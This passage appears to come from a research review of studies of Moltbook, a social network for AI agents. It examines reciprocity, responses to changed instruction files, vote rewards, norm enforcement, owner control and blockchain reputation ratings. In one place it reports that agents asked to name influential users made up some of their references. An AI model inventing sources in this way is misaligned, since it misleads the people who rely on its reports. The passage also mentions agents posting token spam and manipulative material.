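Holtz's figure is much higher partly because it includes replies to comments, where back-and-forth exchanges would show up. The population was also much smaller, about 6,000 active agents, so the same agents were more likely to meet again. Then, on 5 February, four accounts flooded the site with about 118,000 comments, according to Li. An account that comments on thousands of posts creates thousands of links that nobody is likely to return.

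Agents also had little time to return a comment. Of those that acted at least five times, 92.7% had become inactive by the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study. The 3.3% may be somewhat too low, because the researchers could not retrieve every nested reply through Moltbook's interface. Even so, all four figures are below the range for human communities.

### What happened when the instructions changed

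Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of Moltbook's instruction files and identified six changes during the 40 days. They conclude that agents respond to hard limits and checklist steps but ignore general advice. For example, one file had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Agents also seldom returned to their own threads, and until about 1 March the checklist had no step for checking replies.

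The before-and-after figures support this conclusion less clearly than the researchers suggest. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly all of this fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to 0.4, an average too low for a limit of 20 to explain. The number of newcomers also nearly tripled, and many of them may only have posted.

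A week later, a new instruction told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the site's main community. Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, but their share of all posts in that community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have fallen by about 79%. Something other than the instruction probably caused most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts.

The redesign of the checklist around 1 March is the best test, because it changed several steps at once:

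- Agents were to stop posting "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell by 48%.
- Replying to activity on their own posts became the top priority. The share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%.
- Upvoting became an explicit step. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

A large change followed only the first of these instructions, but the data end four days after the researchers first archived the new checklist. Telling agents to post less may work faster than telling them to pay attention to one another.

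### Do agents respond to rewards?

In *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues present a more social picture of the same site, concluding that agents respond strongly to social rewards and enforce the norms of their communities. They also find low reciprocity, at 2.9%, so the disagreement is about whether votes and norms affect what agents do.

To test the effect of rewards, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. They take a share above 50% as a sign that the reward led the agent to post more. The share was about 60% for agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with little.

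This measure depends on how often an agent posts, even if votes have no effect.

*Example: if an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share that comes later is (n − 1) / 2n.*
*That is 33% for an agent with 3 posts and 45% for an agent with 10.*

The low share among agents with little karma could therefore mean only that they posted a few times. The formula never reaches 50%, so it cannot explain the 60%, but timing might. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90% to 32% around 5 February. If votes also became scarcer, agents that stayed on the site would tend to have written their most upvoted post early and most of their other posts after it.

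Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their own profile after their most upvoted post than before it, and they attribute this drift to the upvotes. However, 57% of all posts in their data were short commands for creating and trading a token, including 356,389 on 9 February alone. If the analysis includes these posts, an agent that started posting such commands would seem to post more and drift from its profile, whatever votes it had received.

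In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used a stricter test. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups and checked whether each group resembled the best-received posts of the previous group more than the worst-received ones. They then shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled scores gave almost the same result, so votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote about or how they phrased it. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it.

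Votes could affect how much agents post, which this test does not measure. But an agent can respond to votes only if it sees them, and for most of this period the checklist did not tell agents to check how their own posts had done. The better evidence, the shuffled comparison, suggests that most agents learned little from the reactions they received.

### Do agents enforce norms?

Feng and colleagues looked for shared norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear convention. In 69% of the communities, at least one group followed one. A recurring format is weak evidence of a norm, though, because agents running on similar models may write similar posts without influencing one another.

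Their evidence for enforcement is more direct. When the token commands spread, agents in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency wrote 886 posts about them, 305 of which were complaints. One agent objected that every other post was token spam. Some complaints appeared in communities that the commands had never reached.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Comments received only 1,084 downvotes, and downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A program that classified how comments related to earlier messages labelled 0.01% of cases as disagreement, but it was trained on human debates and may miss the ways agents disagree.

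Both findings can be correct. Feng and colleagues searched for reactions to one conspicuous violation, while Zerhoudi and colleagues averaged over the whole site, where 305 complaints among more than a million posts would barely change the result. The complaints were also separate posts, which a count of downvotes or hostile comments would miss. The periods the two studies cover overlap almost entirely, so timing explains little of the disagreement.

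Manik and Wang (2026) found a similar reaction to risky advice in an early study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They classified 18.4% of 39,026 posts as likely to prompt other agents to act, because the posts contained words such as "run", "use" or "must". Replies to these posts contained warnings more often than replies to other posts. The researchers identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", so a reply that merely discussed a security problem could count as one. They also had only 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts, whereas Holtz's data contained eight per post.

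Even if the warnings were genuine, they may not reflect a norm that formed on Moltbook. Developers train their models to caution users about dangerous instructions, and agents could bring this habit to the site. To show that the norm emerged there, researchers would need to find that agents became more likely to warn after seeing others do so.

Complaining also differs from withholding help, the enforcement that sustains cooperation in theory. An agent that posts token spam loses nothing when another agent complains, unless others then stop reading or upvoting its posts. Negative karma did not seem to reduce the attention agents received either. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, posts by agents with negative karma averaged 63 comments, compared with about five for all posts.

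### Human control, memory and stakes

It is often unclear whether an agent or its owner decided what to post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Outsiders cannot see these instructions, so they cannot tell whether an agent that defends a norm is following them or its model's default behavior. The security company Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, and the news site 404 Media reported that a flaw allowed people to post as any agent.

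Li used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous activity from human influence. An agent that follows its checklist should post at regular intervals, while an owner who steps in makes the intervals irregular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of six viral themes, including a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

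However, irregular timing is ambiguous. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active lasting accounts and took it as a sign of automation, because many of these accounts acted in bursts less than a second apart. Li's percentages are therefore rough estimates, but they are still a good reason not to treat everything on Moltbook as a language model's choice.

Memory is another obstacle to reciprocity. *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among those that carry information from one session to the next, so Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in describing the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions. But an agent may record little in that file about who treated it well. When Li, Li and Zhou posted questions asking agents to name influential users, the agents did not agree on any and made up some of their references.

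Karma is a poor guide to how agents behave on Moltbook, although in principle it could replace memory, as the record of past gifts did in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts, and karma was almost unrelated to how active an agent was. Agents also have little reason to protect their karma, because the site offers no reward for taking part.

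### Replying is not the same as helping

Unlike a gift in the donor game, a comment requires almost no sacrifice from an agent and may not benefit the recipient. None of the Moltbook studies described here measured help that requires the helper to sacrifice something, or whether third parties reward such help.

Low reciprocity on Moltbook is therefore not evidence against indirect reciprocity. No two agents met twice in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, so reciprocity by the Moltbook researchers' measure would be 0% there, even in the populations where every donor gave. Two agents that exchanged comments all day would score 100% even if neither helped the other.

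### Ratings and payments between deployed agents

Markets where agents pay one another fit the theory better, because choosing a bad partner costs money. One proposed standard, ERC-8004, is meant to give such agents reputations through public registries on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. Since January 2026, its registries on the Ethereum blockchain have let agents record feedback on one another.

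So far the feedback seems too unreliable to support cooperation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings on three blockchains and found that most were near the top of the scale. When an agent was registered on more than one blockchain, its scores on them were not significantly correlated. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a study in which few ratings came with any evidence that the two parties had dealt with each other. A single top rating was enough to lift a typical rated agent's score above 90, and submitting one cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on another blockchain.

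In Nowak and Sigmund's terms, such ratings leave q, the chance of knowing a partner's true reputation, close to zero. An agent that can buy a good score for a few cents doesn't need to earn one by treating others well.

Payment records may be harder to fake. *Anduin* (2026) used 157 days of payments on x402, a system through which agents buy online services, to build a reputation score for each seller. The score ranked a buyer's next seller first for 23.6% of buyers. So past payments help predict future ones, but buyers may have chosen the same sellers because of price, advertising or default settings. A direct test would check whether a seller that cheats one buyer loses other customers, and whether new buyers also avoid it.
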